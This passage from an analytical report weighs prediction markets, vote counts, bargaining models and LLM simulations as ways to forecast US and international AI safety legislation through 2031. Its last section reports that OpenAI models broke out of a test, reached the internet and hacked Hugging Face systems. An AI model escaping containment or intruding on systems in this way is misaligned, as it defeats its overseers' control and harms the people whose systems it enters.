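A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* reports that a day trader, Foster McCoy, bought thousands of contracts in August 2025 at about 40 cents each on Google's Gemini being the best AI model that month. At that price, someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 10 cents per contract. Someone who thinks it has a 30% chance would rather buy the opposite contract for 60 cents. Trading stops when neither side wants more, so people read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. But traders can also make money by guessing what others will pay next. McCoy sold at 87 cents, before anyone knew the result.

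A market's price depends on how much money is behind each opinion. One person betting $1,000 counts for more than fifty people betting $10 each, which is fine if the big bettor has done the research. In a busy market, if someone pushes the price too far, other traders profit by pushing it back. With only a handful of traders, the price may stay wrong.

Like Kalshi, Polymarket takes real money, but in cryptocurrency. Manifold uses play money, which makes it easy to open a market on almost anything but gives people less reason to research the answer. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine people's probabilities without any trading, so nobody pays a fee or needs a large stake to influence the result. But forecasters also lose no money if they never update their probabilities, so the combined forecast can include outdated ones.

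Distant deadlines especially distort prices in real-money markets. Suppose an exchange offered a contract on the draft question about a coordinated safety programme, which runs to the end of 2031, and everyone was certain the answer would be "no". A trader who can earn 4% a year in a savings account would pay only about 82 cents today for a "no" contract that pays a dollar in five years, so "yes" could trade at 18 cents even though nobody expected it. Some exchanges reduce this effect by paying interest on money held in open bets.

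Prices of very unlikely events also tend to be too high. On Polymarket, people could bet on whether the Trump administration would announce looser restrictions on exporting AI technology to China by 22 May 2026. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, shows people buying "yes" for a tenth of a cent near the end, including one who paid $1 for 1,000 contracts. On the other side, a trader put up about $2,000 to make $2. Few people want to make that trade, especially if it ties up their money for months. Fees also discourage them, though here they were only $183 on about $41,000 of trading. A price of 3% for a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the chance is 3% rather than 1%.

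### The market on a federal safety bill

On 12 November 2025, Polymarket opened a contract that pays out if a bill with at least one of four provisions becomes federal law by the end of 2026. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists them:

- a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems
- limits on training, such as a maximum number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)
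- a ban on using AI for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers
- a requirement for human oversight of AI systems

These criteria are broader than the title suggests. A ban on chatbots in a single industry could meet the third, and a line in a defence bill requiring human approval for some uses of AI might meet the fourth. A law against harmful AI-generated content is apparently not enough. In 2025 Congress outlawed publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, yet Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that the same contract for that year settled as "no".

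Kalshi has a similar contract, which stood at 32% in March 2026. Its rules, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, also count a law that stops Americans from using language models from abroad. The contract would therefore pay out if Chinese chatbots were banned, even if the ban's only purpose was to protect American companies.

In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's price for the U.S. enacting an AI safety bill before 2027 was 28%, and people had traded $98,173 since the market opened. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2026) lists the price at 30% on 18 May, with no trades in the previous 24 hours and only $1,900 in open orders. By 3 June the price was 9% and total trading had reached $99,437, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* The price had fallen 21 points in sixteen days on roughly $1,200 of trading. Orrery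 also shows a seven-point drop in one day, to 23%, on $151.51 of trading.

No identifiable news explains the fall. Polymarket's page already mentioned gridlock in Congress and the administration's preference for light regulation when the price was 28%, so neither was new. The passage of time explains very little, because if the chance of a law had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, 30% on 18 May would have become 28% by 3 June. A single trader could have caused most of the fall, and nobody can tell from the price alone whether that trader knew something about Congress or just wanted the money back.

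Public concern about AI rose sharply in September, but too late to affect this contract. Everett and Gold reported on 16 September that Congress had essentially no time left to act before the midterm elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). The Democratic majorities elected in November take their seats in January, after the contract expires. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the outgoing Congress may restrict exports of AI chips (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but this would meet none of the four provisions.

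A 9% chance in early June would shrink to about 1% by 5 December if it is again spread evenly over the remaining days. The 1% figure is probably a little low, because Congress often finishes large bills in December. A contract for 2027 could well have risen over the same months. Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for safety rules on the most advanced models, although a Democratic Congress and a Republican president may not agree on any.

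Traders have bet far more on other AI questions. By 28 October they had put $6 million into a Polymarket contract on when Anthropic would list its shares, according to CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO*. That is about sixty times the total for the safety bill.

### A contest question with 820 forecasters

Metaculus had a broader question, with more forecasters, in its 2026 contest with Astral Codex Ten. In late July, the 820 forecasters on *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance of either happening in 2026. Most of that 21% was probably for an executive order, which does not need Congress. The forecasters already knew about the June order on voluntary testing but seem not to have expected it to count. The page lists a "watered down" order as one reason for a lower forecast.

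The contest has a $10,000 prize pool, but it ranks entrants on their forecasts at an early deadline. Later updates affect only Metaculus' own leaderboard, so the prize gives forecasters no reason to keep the 21% forecast current. When there is no news, the forecast probability that something will happen within the year should fall roughly in a straight line from the base rate to zero. One reader on Astral Codex Ten complained that many of the previous year's forecasts had done only that. A falling forecast may therefore reflect the passage of time rather than a change in politics.

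### The US–China safety channel

Just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Polymarket opened a group of contracts on what the administration would announce by 22 May. One would resolve to "Yes" only if the administration definitively announced an "AI safety channel", meaning any dialogue or formal means of communication with China about AI safety, risk or governance.

On 13 May the contract had seven traders and $72 of volume. A single trade of twenty contracts, worth $20 in all, moved "yes" from 62 cents to 38 cents, according to Struct. The buyer of "no" had been buying "yes" a couple of hours earlier. Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* shows a price of 47% on $151 of volume at another point that day. By 18 May the price had dropped to 8% and volume had grown to $11,807, according to a later copy of Polymarket's page.

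After Trump's visit, China's foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not formally announced it, although Trump and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It was debatable whether these statements amounted to a definitive announcement by the administration.

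The contract appears to have settled as "yes". On 24 May, two days after the deadline, Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit* listed "yes" at 100 cents, up from 6.2 cents a day earlier. Traders probably knew what the two governments had said but misjudged how the rule would apply to it.

The dialogue itself took longer to establish. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the two governments discussed it in May but did not formalise it then. On 20 September, four months after the deadline, Bessent said the dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. The two governments were still developing that alert channel in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

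Under a stricter rule that required a formal launch, "no" would have been the correct answer for 22 May. But anyone who took the 8% to mean that the two governments would not set up a channel would have been wrong by the autumn. When the deadline is eleven days after opening, the price can be low even if the event is almost certain to happen within the year. To estimate whether the event will happen at all, a forecaster needs the same question with several deadlines.

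### Who decides what happened

When traders dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 outcomes decided this way and found that in 36 of them, some voters had bets on the outcome, and all of those voters sided with their own bets. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* cites a Bloomberg report that nine accounts hold more than half of the tokens used in these votes.

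In June 2026, more than $120 million on Polymarket depended on whether a memorandum between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". Critics considered it an interim measure, but 99% of the voting power backed "yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). A US–China agreement to pause AI training for six months while negotiators worked on the details could lead to a similar dispute.

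The rules can also change after people have bet. Polymarket had a contract on when Anthropic would release its Mythos model. After Anthropic released Fable, a related but more limited model, Polymarket added a clause that counted any model Anthropic described as "Mythos-class". Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that the change infuriated traders who had bet on other dates.

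Play-money markets can also be hard to settle. Traders on Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety* bet on whether the administration would announce the closure of the government's AI testing body in 2025. The administration renamed the body, dropping the word "safety". A moderator treated this as a reorganisation and settled the question as "no". One user objected that a body no longer devoted to safety met the spirit of a "yes". A market on a coordinated safety programme would be hard to settle for the same reason if a government changed the programme's purpose but kept its staff.

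### The price of a training pause

On 10 October 2026, Polymarket said on social media that its traders saw a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors in AI infrastructure that the figure was too high to ignore. The article did not say how many people had traded or what would count as a pause.

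At the end of November, Vedomosti's *Anthropic отложила обучение новой модели Claude до января 2027 года* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training a new Claude model until January 2027 and would move more than 100 employees to safety work. The October contract had presumably settled as "no" by then, but the delay suggests that the traders were right to take the possibility seriously. The announcement might not have satisfied a strict resolution rule, however, because a company that delays one model may keep training others.

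A voluntary pause also says little about what governments will do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the essay announcing the delay that the government should be able to suspend training when safety measures fall behind a model's abilities. A market on whether Congress will grant that power would be a much closer proxy for a coordinated safety programme.

Publicity can move prices too. Blockworks' *Thursday links* describes an example from Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford. During a Virginia attorney general race, unverified claims about exit polls moved the markets. People on social media reported the price change as breaking news, and the price then moved further. Someone who treats the news coverage and the price as separate evidence would count the same rumour twice.

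### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are starting to match the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes programs that have an ordinary model such as Claude split up a long research task, read many sources and return a probability with reasons. One forecast took five minutes and cost $8. The founder of one start-up told Scott Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed, because a program can search hundreds of markets for mistakes that people don't have time to find. The profits are therefore only indirect evidence of skill on any one hard question.

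The Metaculus Cup compares people and AI systems more directly. Each season, both answer about fifty questions, including political ones about who will win Nepal's elections and whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer round, two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, while a Preseen system had fallen to fortieth. With so few questions, luck affects the rankings a great deal, and Alexander considers the best people and the best systems too close to separate. A projection from Metaculus' data had the best systems matching the best people around the start of 2027.

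Alexander asked two of these systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Both figures are below the 3–15% that Plan A gives its own proposal, and below the 5% on Metaculus for a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Plan A's first inspections could work without cryptography. Alexander, who helped to write the Plan A scenario, did not accept the low figures. The systems have performed well in tests on events that settle within months, but a treaty of this kind would be unlike anything in those tests.

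That objection is fair, though convenient for a supporter of the plan. The system's method may also have made its estimate too low. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, it supported its answer of 7% with a list of requirements that would all have to be met. If it approached the treaty the same way and treated the steps as independent, its 1% could be several times too low. The two systems' agreement is not much reassurance, because they may use similar underlying models and read the same websites.

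These systems suit this subject mainly because they don't need a contract, so nobody has to find traders, tie up money until 2031 or persuade token holders that a treaty is permanent. For about $800, a forecaster could ask a system a hundred versions of the draft question on a coordinated safety programme, changing the deadline, the budget or the number of laboratories each time. The forecaster could also check whether the answers were consistent. If the system gave a programme a better chance of reaching $20 billion than of reaching $2 billion, with everything else the same, its other answers would deserve little trust.

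## Counting votes and modelling decision-makers

Market prices and panel averages give a probability but don't show whose agreement a programme would need. For an American law, a forecaster can count those people. The number who support AI rules rose in November 2026, but it is still well short of what is needed to pass a law strict enough to create a coordinated safety programme.

### Feasible if someone tries

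*Political feasibility* is how likely a policy is to be adopted and carried out, given the people involved, their interests and the rules they work under. In *Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (2012), the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of physics, which make a policy impossible, from soft constraints, such as budgets, institutions and culture, which only make success less likely. People can change soft constraints over time.

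The Senate filibuster is a soft constraint, although it can look permanent. It lets a minority block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, but a simple majority could change the Senate rules that allow it. Almost all obstacles to a safety programme are soft in this sense, so people who call such a programme "infeasible" usually mean it is improbable for now.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith measure how feasible an outcome is by how likely people would be to succeed if they tried. This is a conditional probability, as is a rating that assumes strong political will. An AI treaty that the Senate would probably approve can therefore still be improbable if no president is likely to propose one.

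### Who can block a change

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. A *veto point* is a stage at which a veto player can block a change. Policy generally becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. Adding a veto player whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference, because that player will accept any change the others accept.

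To see how this sorts bills, suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, current law is at 1, and everyone accepts any new law closer to their ideal than current law is. The president's ideal is 2, so the president will accept anything up to 3. The senator whose vote would end a filibuster has an ideal of 4 and will accept anything up to 7. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and the last senator needed for that has an ideal of 3 and will accept anything up to 5. The House favours stricter rules than the Senate at every stage.

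| Strictness of the bill | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | The president signs it |
| 3 to 5 | The president vetoes it and Congress overrides the veto |
| 5 to 7 | Congress passes it and the veto kills it |
| Above 7 | The filibuster stops it |

If the president's ideal moved from 2 to 4, every bill up to 7 could become law, even if nobody in Congress changed their mind. The theory shows which bills cannot pass, but not how likely the others are to pass, because a bill that everyone would accept may still fail if nobody spends time on it.

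### The count after the 2026 elections

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. These include two independents who sit with them, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* (2026). In the House they reached 260 of 435 seats after a recount on 3 December. CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections* reports that Republicans are favoured to win both of the Louisiana seats that remain open until runoffs on 12 December. The table assumes that Republicans win them, that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

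| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans in the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 25% |

Each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed, except in the first row, where Democrats have votes to spare. Overriding a veto is harder in the Senate, because it requires votes from a larger share of the president's party.

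Turning the count into a probability requires an assumption about how senators decide. If each of the 44 Republicans independently had a 20% chance of supporting a bill, there would be about a 98% chance of finding at least four supporters and a 25% chance of finding at least eleven. But senators of the same party tend to vote together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the party breaks with the president, and that each Republican has a 92% chance of supporting the bill if it does and a 12% chance if it doesn't. Each senator's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance of finding at least four supporters falls to 81% and the chance of finding at least eleven falls to 11%. Nearly all of that 11% comes from the case where the party breaks with the president, so someone forecasting an override should focus more on what could cause that break than on individual senators.

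Between 1789 and 2024, Congress overrode about 7% of vetoes in which the president returned the bill to it. President Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode one of those vetoes, on the annual defence bill, by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

Trump wouldn't necessarily veto every AI bill. Before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but on 20 November he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that he opposes burdensome AI regulation but has said he favours kill switches.

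### Bills that could pass

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He doubts that rules strong enough to slow AI development could get 67, and expects that only another shock at least as alarming as those of 2026 would change that. Some milder measures, including tighter controls on chip exports and a requirement that companies stop China from stealing their models, might attract 70 to 90 senators.

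The evidence of support is clearest for limits on chip exports. In January, a House committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which as introduced would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Proposals on the models themselves are less advanced. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar hope to agree on a bill Klobuchar is drafting about nuclear and biological threats, which would make developers work with government experts to test their models. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a House draft that would authorise $100 million a year for the federal AI testing centre (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

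These measures look very different when judged by the draft question on a coordinated safety programme, which requires at least $2 billion for safety or a legal power to stop training.

| Measure | Sign of support | Would it settle the draft question as "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China | A 42–2 vote in committee | No, because it does not bind laboratories to safety rules |
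| More money for the testing centre | A draft from both parties | No, because $100 million is a twentieth of the threshold |
| Tests for nuclear and biological risks | Interest from Cruz and Klobuchar | Only if officials could stop training |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities | No |
| No further training until models are secure from theft | Nobody in Congress likes the theft, in Wiblin's view | Possibly, if the law's main purposes include preventing loss of control or mass casualties |
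| A pause and a ban on superintelligence | Progressive lawmakers and some AI company staff | Yes |

The fifth measure is the most interesting for a forecaster because lawmakers hostile to China could give officials a power to stop training that they would not grant out of fear of AI alone. The question might resolve as "no" because of the law's stated purpose, but an official could still use the law to slow development.

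AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for a kill switch, under which certain companies would have to remain able to stop their own systems after a breach. This requirement would not give any official the power to stop a training run.

Lawmakers also disagree about state laws. The June draft would have prevented states from regulating the development of frontier models. In November Trahan published a revised outline of a related bill that would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Democrats may prefer the new version, but some of the Republicans needed for 60 votes wanted a federal law mainly to replace the state ones.

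### Three routes through Congress

One way past a veto is to attach a measure to a bill that the president can't easily refuse. In early December, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a version of the defence bill has passed every year for half a century. The year before, the chipmaker Nvidia led a lobbying campaign that, with White House support, removed a similar measure from that year's bill. This route therefore gives Congress more bargaining power, but it still has to negotiate with the White House. Wiblin suggests using the route to fund the testing centre, which seems realistic, but a power to halt training would face much more resistance.

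Democrats could also pass some spending with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. That would avoid the filibuster, but the president could still veto it.

A second proposal, recommended in Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, is a special committee drawn from both chambers to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) asked the two candidates for Democratic leader to consider both a Senate committee and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, backed a joint committee but lost to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a position, and some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select panel to protect their committees' jurisdiction, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy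 Roundup*.

A new committee would leave all the veto players in the count in place. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, explains that the version Senator Ben Ray Luján requested in September would hold hearings and recommend policy while existing committees kept their powers. It might produce a better bill and win over a few senators, but earlier efforts are not encouraging. In 2024, a group that Schumer formed recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports no major push for safeguards since. If Congress creates the committee, a forecaster should raise the odds of a safety programme only slightly.

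The third route is a narrow bill on which both parties already agree. Cruz thinks a new committee "makes no sense" but hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk. This route probably has the best chance of producing a safety law by the end of 2028 because the bill would include only what both parties accept, which would also make the law modest.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most demanding bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison,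 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The ban also covers systems that show warning signs, namely the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would have to submit plans before starting work, and the new department would seek international agreements for the same ban. The bill would almost certainly count as a coordinated safety programme if it became law and took effect by the end of 2031.

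The bill's prospects are poor in this Congress and the next. Sanders intends to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If 40 of the 56 Democrats supported it, ending debate would require 20 Republican votes and overriding a veto would require 27, more than half of the Republican senators. Even sympathetic groups have reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". The bill may still matter, because a senator who rejects a ban can present compulsory testing as the moderate choice. That would make a weaker law more likely but do little to raise the chance of a coordinated programme.

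### Forecasting a bargain from positions

Vote counting assumes that each person's position is fixed. In the 1980s the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, of New York University, built a model in which positions move as people bargain. Experts on the subject supply three numbers for everyone with a stake in a decision: the outcome they want, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they care about this issue compared with other issues (its salience), and how much influence they have.

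Multiplying influence by salience gives each actor's weight. A first forecast is the weighted median, the position with half the total weight on either side. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining. In each round, actors work out whether pressing another actor to move is worth the risk, given which side everyone else would take. Those under strong pressure shift or accept a compromise. The simulation stops when another round would change little.

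The invented figures below illustrate the first step for American AI law, on a scale from 0 (no binding rules) to 100 (a ban on superintelligence).

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 15 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Republicans in Congress | 30 | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| AI companies | 40 | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Democrats in Congress | 60 | 70 | 70% | 49 |
| Campaign groups | 85 | 16 | 100% | 16 |

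The weights add up to 200, and the weighted median is 40, the companies' position. If AI became the president's top priority, with a salience of 100%, the median would drop to 30, because the president is the most powerful opponent of regulation and would be trying harder. If the president's position also moved to 50, the median would be 50. Greater attention to AI can therefore make strict rules less likely when it comes from someone who opposes them.

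The method forecasts a position on a scale, so a forecaster must still estimate the probability that a law passes. It can also miss legal barriers. For example, it might forecast a compromise at 40 even if the president would veto anything above 30 and Congress could not override the veto. The actual outcome might then be no law.

Bueno de Mesquita has often cited an accuracy of about 90%, a figure that comes from the CIA's experience with Policon, an early version of his model. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, described that experience in *Factions and Policon*, which appeared in a 1995 collection of declassified articles. According to Feder, traditional analysis also scored well, but the model's forecasts were less vague and hit the "bull's eye" twice as often. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the 90% figure suggests on its own.

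Critics object that a hit rate means little unless outsiders know how hard the questions were. If nine out of ten disputes end with no change, someone who always predicts no change will be right 90% of the time. Many of the forecasts were secret or made for private clients, so outsiders can't check the full record. Scholz, Calbert and Smith had to reconstruct the method in *Unravelling Bueno De Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011) because no published account was complete. *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues, compared models on European laws and found that a simpler method, a weighted average of positions, was hard to beat.

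For AI policy, the table of inputs is probably the most useful part. It lets two forecasters who disagree about a law see whether they differ over what the president wants or over how much the companies matter.

### Simulated politicians

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the experts' numbers with AI role-play. The main project, from September 2026, tests how well language models predict the fate and effects of AI policies. An appendix describes a pilot on whether governments would adopt two rules: a licence for training frontier models in 2028, and a lighter duty to report large training runs.

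In the pilot, a language model plays politicians, voters, AI companies, national security agencies and research laboratories. Each stakeholder weighs five goals: re-election, party success, the economy, national security and AI safety. Safety is usually not the main one. Each stakeholder scores the rule from −2 to +2 and states how much AI matters to them at that moment. A simulated government then weights the replies by electoral power and returns a probability that the rule is adopted.

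| Situation | Training licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a minor issue | 8% | 18% |
| An election is near | 18% | 62% |
| The economy is shrinking | 8% | 72% |
| Voters blame AI for high unemployment | 72% | 72% |
| An AI incident has just hit the power grid | 82% | 82% |

After an incident, the licence goes from very unlikely to very likely, and its extra burden on companies no longer affects the estimate. In a shrinking economy, the estimates for the two rules diverge because the licence conflicts with growth. Both patterns are plausible. The exact figures are less trustworthy because the ten cells contain only five different values, which suggests that the language model tends to produce the same few numbers. A sample briefing elsewhere in the paper puts the likelihood of a licence at 4%.

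Nobody has checked these ten estimates against real outcomes, and Le and colleagues call them scenario estimates, not predictions. They separately tested the simulation on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without names or hints. It got 77% right overall, 95% on clear cases and 66% on hard ones. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.11. A perfect score is zero, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25 on yes-or-no outcomes.

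The scoring was generous because a partial or pending decision counted as a success if the forecast fell between 25% and 75%. The language model's training data may also have included some of the outcomes. To address this, Le and colleagues invented eight cases and reversed the incentives in five real ones, and the simulation gave the expected answer every time. This is good evidence that the simulation responds to the incentives in the description, but little evidence that senators would respond to a real attack in the same way.

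In the main project, predicting whether a measure passed using only its jurisdiction achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on adopted and failed measures) of 0.86. A language model given information about the bill scored 0.80, or 0.89 when also given the events that came before. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore come from information about which legislatures tend to pass measures. Of 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, 14 (2.5%) became law, close to the rate for bills in general. Le and colleagues have saved 68 dated predictions to score after the current Congress ends on 3 January, which will provide a cleaner test.

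Even if the pilot's figures were right, a forecaster would still need to estimate the chance of an incident. If that chance were 10%, the overall probability of the licence would be 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 82%, or about 15%. If the chance of an incident were 30%, the overall probability would also be about 30%.

### Presidents, Beijing and the years after a vote

The president can do a good deal without Congress. The executive branch created the federal testing centre without a law, and it needed no vote for June's order on voluntary testing, September's accord with the AI companies or November's Commerce Department rule on chips in overseas data centres. Spending billions would usually need Congress, and a later president can cancel an order, as Trump cancelled Joe Biden's. But because the president can both veto laws and act alone, a change of mind in the White House would make both a law and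 an executive programme more likely.

The vote count also covers only 2027 and 2028, but the draft question runs to the end of 2031, and a new president takes office in January 2029. Suppose the chance of a programme is 5% before then and, if none has started, 20% in the remaining three years. The total chance is then 24%, and most of it falls under a president and Congress not yet elected.

An agreement with China needs Beijing's consent, which outsiders can't predict by counting votes. They don't know how many people around President Xi Jinping could block a deal or what those people want, so any inputs to a bargaining model would be guesses. Le and colleagues simulated thirteen actors bargaining over American chip controls. The actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions required each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions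 did. The result depended on the instructions, so it can't show whether the two governments would cooperate.

In the United States, Senate consent to a treaty takes about as many votes as overriding a veto. Consent would be much easier to get, though, because at least eleven Republicans would be following a president who had signed the treaty rather than defying one, as an override would require.

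Adoption doesn't guarantee implementation, as NASA's missed deadline for finding asteroids showed. The House draft authorises $100 million a year, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Le and colleagues try to allow for implementation by multiplying each measure's chance of adoption by a rating of how well it would work. The licence scores 0.06 and a ban on AI voices in unsolicited phone calls scores 0.66, but the scores don't account for how much harm each measure would prevent.

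If Congress passed a law over a veto, the president who had tried to stop it would still choose the officials who enforced it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, those officials would include the first head of the Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Senate could reject a nominee but couldn't appoint one itself. A forecaster who gives such a law a 10% chance should therefore give a noticeably lower chance to a working programme before 2029.

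## Sudden shifts, secrecy and forecasts that influence events

The vote count depends on the assumption that the politics of 2027 will resemble those of late 2026, just as a base rate depends on the future resembling the past. Political scientists who study policy change have found that such assumptions hold for long periods and then fail badly.

### Long calm and short bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a policy can stay almost the same for decades while a small circle of officials, companies and experts runs it, then change drastically once outsiders take an interest. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they neglect most problems and react strongly to the few they notice. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues later measured yearly changes in each category of US federal spending since the 1940s.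 Most changes were small and a few were enormous, with fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would produce.

An average yearly rate therefore combines two very different kinds of year. Suppose a safety law has a 1% chance of passing in a quiet year and a 25% chance in a year of intense attention, and one year in eight brings intense attention. The average is 4%, which is a sensible forecast for a distant year, but it is four times the chance in a quiet year and about a sixth of the chance in a year of intense attention.

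John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some bursts of attention produce laws and others don't. Officials have to take a problem seriously, somebody must have a worked-out solution ready, and the politicians in power must be willing to act. Kingdon calls the short period when all three conditions hold a policy window. An accident or an election can open one. The book draws on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In 94% of them, people described the president's administration as important, compared with 26% for the press. The press figure might be higher now because of social media, but the gap is a reason to give more weight to a change in the administration's position than to a month of alarming headlines.

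Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines *focusing events*, sudden events that push an issue up the political agenda. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989. Congress then passed a strict law with no opposing votes in the final roll calls, and the president signed it in August 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to much less legislation. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already organised, and each side drew its own lesson from the accident. AI is probably closer to nuclear power, because companies and campaigners were spending heavily on lobbying before anything went wrong.

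How long attention lasts matters as much as how intense it is. If a law has a monthly chance g of passing while attention lasts, and attention has a monthly chance a of ending, the probability that the law passes before attention ends is roughly g / (g + a). With g at 3% and a at 10%, that is 3/13, or about 23%. If a is halved to 5%, the probability rises to about 38%.

### The alarm of September 2026

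By 9 September 2026, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, connected to the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Hindustan Times reported that hundreds of AI agents took part in the hack. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

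Members of Congress responded the next day. Democrat Ro Khanna called for a federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation, Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked for urgent talks with China. A Senate subcommittee under Republican Josh Hawley was already investigating the hack.

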